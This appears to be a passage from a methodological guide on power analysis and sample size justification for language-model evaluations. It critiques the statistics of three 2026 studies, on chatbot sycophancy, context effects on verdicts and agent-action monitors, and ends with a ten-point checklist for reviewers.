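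A study can narrow its claim from the 14 subjects to the exact 300 questions, which removes the error from choosing those questions. If chance in the answers contributes 0.1175 to the variance, as in the earlier example, two answers per question in each condition can detect an average effect of 3.9 points on this fixed set. This takes 1,200 answers, almost as many as the 1,242 in the original design, so narrowing the claim helps if questions are scarce but not if model calls are expensive.

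Researchers can raise the target effect, but only for a reason that would be valid even with an unlimited budget. For example, if the second check turned out to cost the tutoring service 3 cents instead of 2, it would pay for itself only above 7.5 points, and 300 questions would be enough.

Finally, the team can publish an estimate without a significance test. The 95% interval would extend about 5 points either side of the estimate, and the team should release the result for every question so that others can combine it with later studies. *Sample Size Justification* cautions that a later meta-analysis justifies a small study only if someone is reasonably likely to carry it out.

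A small study can also be worthwhile if somebody has to decide anyway. With 300 questions and the usual threshold, the tutoring service would wrongly find an increase 2.5% of the time when there is none, and miss a true 5-point increase about 50% of the time. If both mistakes are equally bad, the service could act on any estimate above 2.5 points, which makes each error rate about 17%. Choosing the two error rates together is called a compromise power analysis.

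### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power of their study using the effect they observed. This is called post-hoc or observed power. In the power formula used for the pilot, the observed effect then replaces the true effect δ. The result depends only on how many standard errors the estimate lies from zero, and so does the p-value of the same test. Each p-value therefore corresponds to exactly one value of observed power:

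| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

A non-significant result always has an observed power of about 50% or less. Researchers who explain such a result by saying their study had only 25% observed power are restating that p was 0.20.

The confidence interval is much more informative than observed power. With 100 questions and a variance of 0.1975, p = 0.20 could come from an estimate of 5.7 points, with an interval from −3.0 to 14.4. With 10,000 questions, the same p-value could come from an estimate of 0.6 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.4. Observed power is 25% in both studies, but only the second rules out an increase of 5 points.

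Researchers can still legitimately recalculate power for the original 5-point target using the ψ found in the study, because this calculation does not use the observed effect.

Lamberti ran each of 36 programming tasks 13 times under each kind of feedback. The sample-size calculation used the effect observed in a pilot of 42 pairs and treated all repetitions as independent. In the finished study, the correlation between paired differences on the same task reached 0.95, which gives a design effect of 12.4. Nobody had calculated whether 36 tasks were enough. Lamberti discloses these problems and reports minimum detectable effects instead of post-hoc power, which "adds nothing to the observed p-values".

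Lamberti adds that researchers can misuse minimum detectable effects in the same way. If they calculate the minimum from the observed variability, an estimate exceeds it whenever p is below about 0.005, so exceeding it adds no evidence beyond the p-value. The minimum is more useful when a result is non-significant. For one model, correctness rose by 27.6 points when the wording of the feedback changed, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the experiment could neither establish nor exclude an effect of that size.

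### Three justifications from 2026

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four chatbots on their consumer websites with the same models accessed through a programming interface. They measured how often the models validated users, softened criticism, accepted a user's framing of a conflict, or sided with both parties to it. They calculated that they needed 796 observations per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, and they used 1,000 prompts.

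Anyone can reproduce the figure of 796 from the inputs in the paper, and the assumed rate of 50% is close to the worst case when the base rate is unknown. The analysis was preregistered, and the paper reports losing only 16 of 19,000 pairs of answers to unusable replies in the fourth measure. It also acknowledges that the calculation assumed independent observations, whereas the analysis grouped them by prompt. This mismatch probably did little harm, because every prompt ran in both conditions, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel.

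The omissions matter more. Klem and Peters give no reason for choosing 7 points. They planned at the 5% level but applied a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests to the first three measures. With that correction, the same calculation gives 1,394 observations per condition, and 1,000 independent observations would have 61% power. The pairing and the three website replies per prompt may have made up for the shortfall, but the plan contains no figure for either.

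The calculation also leaves out errors by the judge model that scored those three measures; the fourth, siding with both parties, needed no judge. On the 83 replies where two human annotators agreed about framing, the published agreement figures imply that the judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 59%. With those error rates, a true difference of 7 points would appear as 2.4 points, and detecting it with separate sets of prompts would take about 6,400 prompts per condition. Sample size is not the main concern for many of the measured differences, which were far larger, up to 31 points on these measures. But Klem and Peters do not report the judge's errors separately for the website and the programming interface, so a difference in those errors could explain part of the result.

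Temkit's study has 8,387 observations, each the difference between a model's verdicts with and without an earlier conversation. They come from only 63 test items, about 133 observations per item. Temkit estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.066 within items, which gives a design effect of 1 + 132 × 0.066, or 9.7, and an effective sample size of about 870. This is a good correction, and it rightly uses the correlation for the difference. Temkit also calculated the main confidence interval by resampling whole items.

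However, Temkit overstates how small an effect the 870 can detect. It states that they give 80% power to detect a d of 0.10 after correction for 22 tests, but the smallest detectable d is 0.13. The 0.10 figure is roughly right only for a single test at the 5% level. The measured effect of 0.17 is larger than both.

The 870 also apply only to a claim about the 12 models in the study. The correlation within models is just 0.026, but each model contributes about 700 observations, so its design effect is about 19. For a claim about new items and new models, the variance of the average, as a share of the total variance, is

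0.026/12 + 0.066/63 + 0.908/8,387 = 0.0033

which corresponds to about 300 independent observations. All these calculations use correlations from the finished study, so they describe its precision but cannot explain why Temkit chose 63 items. A pilot supported the choice of ten repetitions per condition, which is a separate question.

The third study, *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), tests language models that approve or reject an agent's planned actions. Han and colleagues preregistered an exact McNemar test, which suits a design where a model judges the same items under different conditions. They also report design effects for items grouped by task, which ranged from 1.00 to 1.48 for the 31 error-free items in one of their two domains. Those 31 items therefore carried about as much information as 21 to 31 independent items. Han and colleagues rightly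 warn against relying on the 1.00, because it came from a condition in which the models rejected almost everything, so there was hardly any variation from which to estimate a correlation.

The study's design effects describe the rejection rate in each condition, but the McNemar test depends on the correlation of the paired differences. Its minimum detectable effects were calculated from the disagreements in the finished study, so they cannot have justified its sample size. The 31 items were all that the domain offered, which is a resource justification, as the paper states. The plan also defined a result as "flat" if the 95% interval lay within 5 points of zero. With 31 pairs, a single disagreement makes the interval too wide, so a comparison on these items alone had almost no chance of meeting that definition.

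### A checklist for reviewers

The order matters, because the answer to the first question determines what the reviewer should count in the later ones.

1. Does the claim cover only the questions in the study, or also new questions, subjects or models? Count the units that the claim treats as a sample. In Temkit's study, that means 63 items, not 8,387 observations.
2. Did the researchers calculate the sample size before they saw the data? If not, the calculation may describe the precision of the study, but it does not justify the sample size.
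3. Is there a target effect, and a reason why a smaller one would not matter? An effect copied from a pilot or an earlier paper needs a separate argument.
4. Does the calculation match the planned test? Check whether the design is paired, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, and whether the significance level includes the correction for several tests.
5. Do the stated inputs reproduce the stated number? If the result is half of what it should be, the researchers may have counted the variance of only one condition.
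6. Where do the base rate and the discordant share come from? Recalculate the power for a less favourable value. If it falls sharply, look for a rule that lets the researchers add questions without seeing the effect.
7. Do the questions come in groups? Look for the number of groups and for an intraclass correlation or effect variation that describes the difference between conditions, not the rate in one of them.
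8. Did a judge model score the replies? Ask for its errors in each condition, and multiply the target effect by sensitivity plus specificity minus one before recalculating the sample size.
9. How many replies were unusable in each condition? Add the two shares. If the sum is close to the target effect or above it, missing replies alone could change the conclusion.
10. If the result is not significant, does the confidence interval exclude the target effect? If it does not, the study is inconclusive, whatever power the researchers calculated afterwards.
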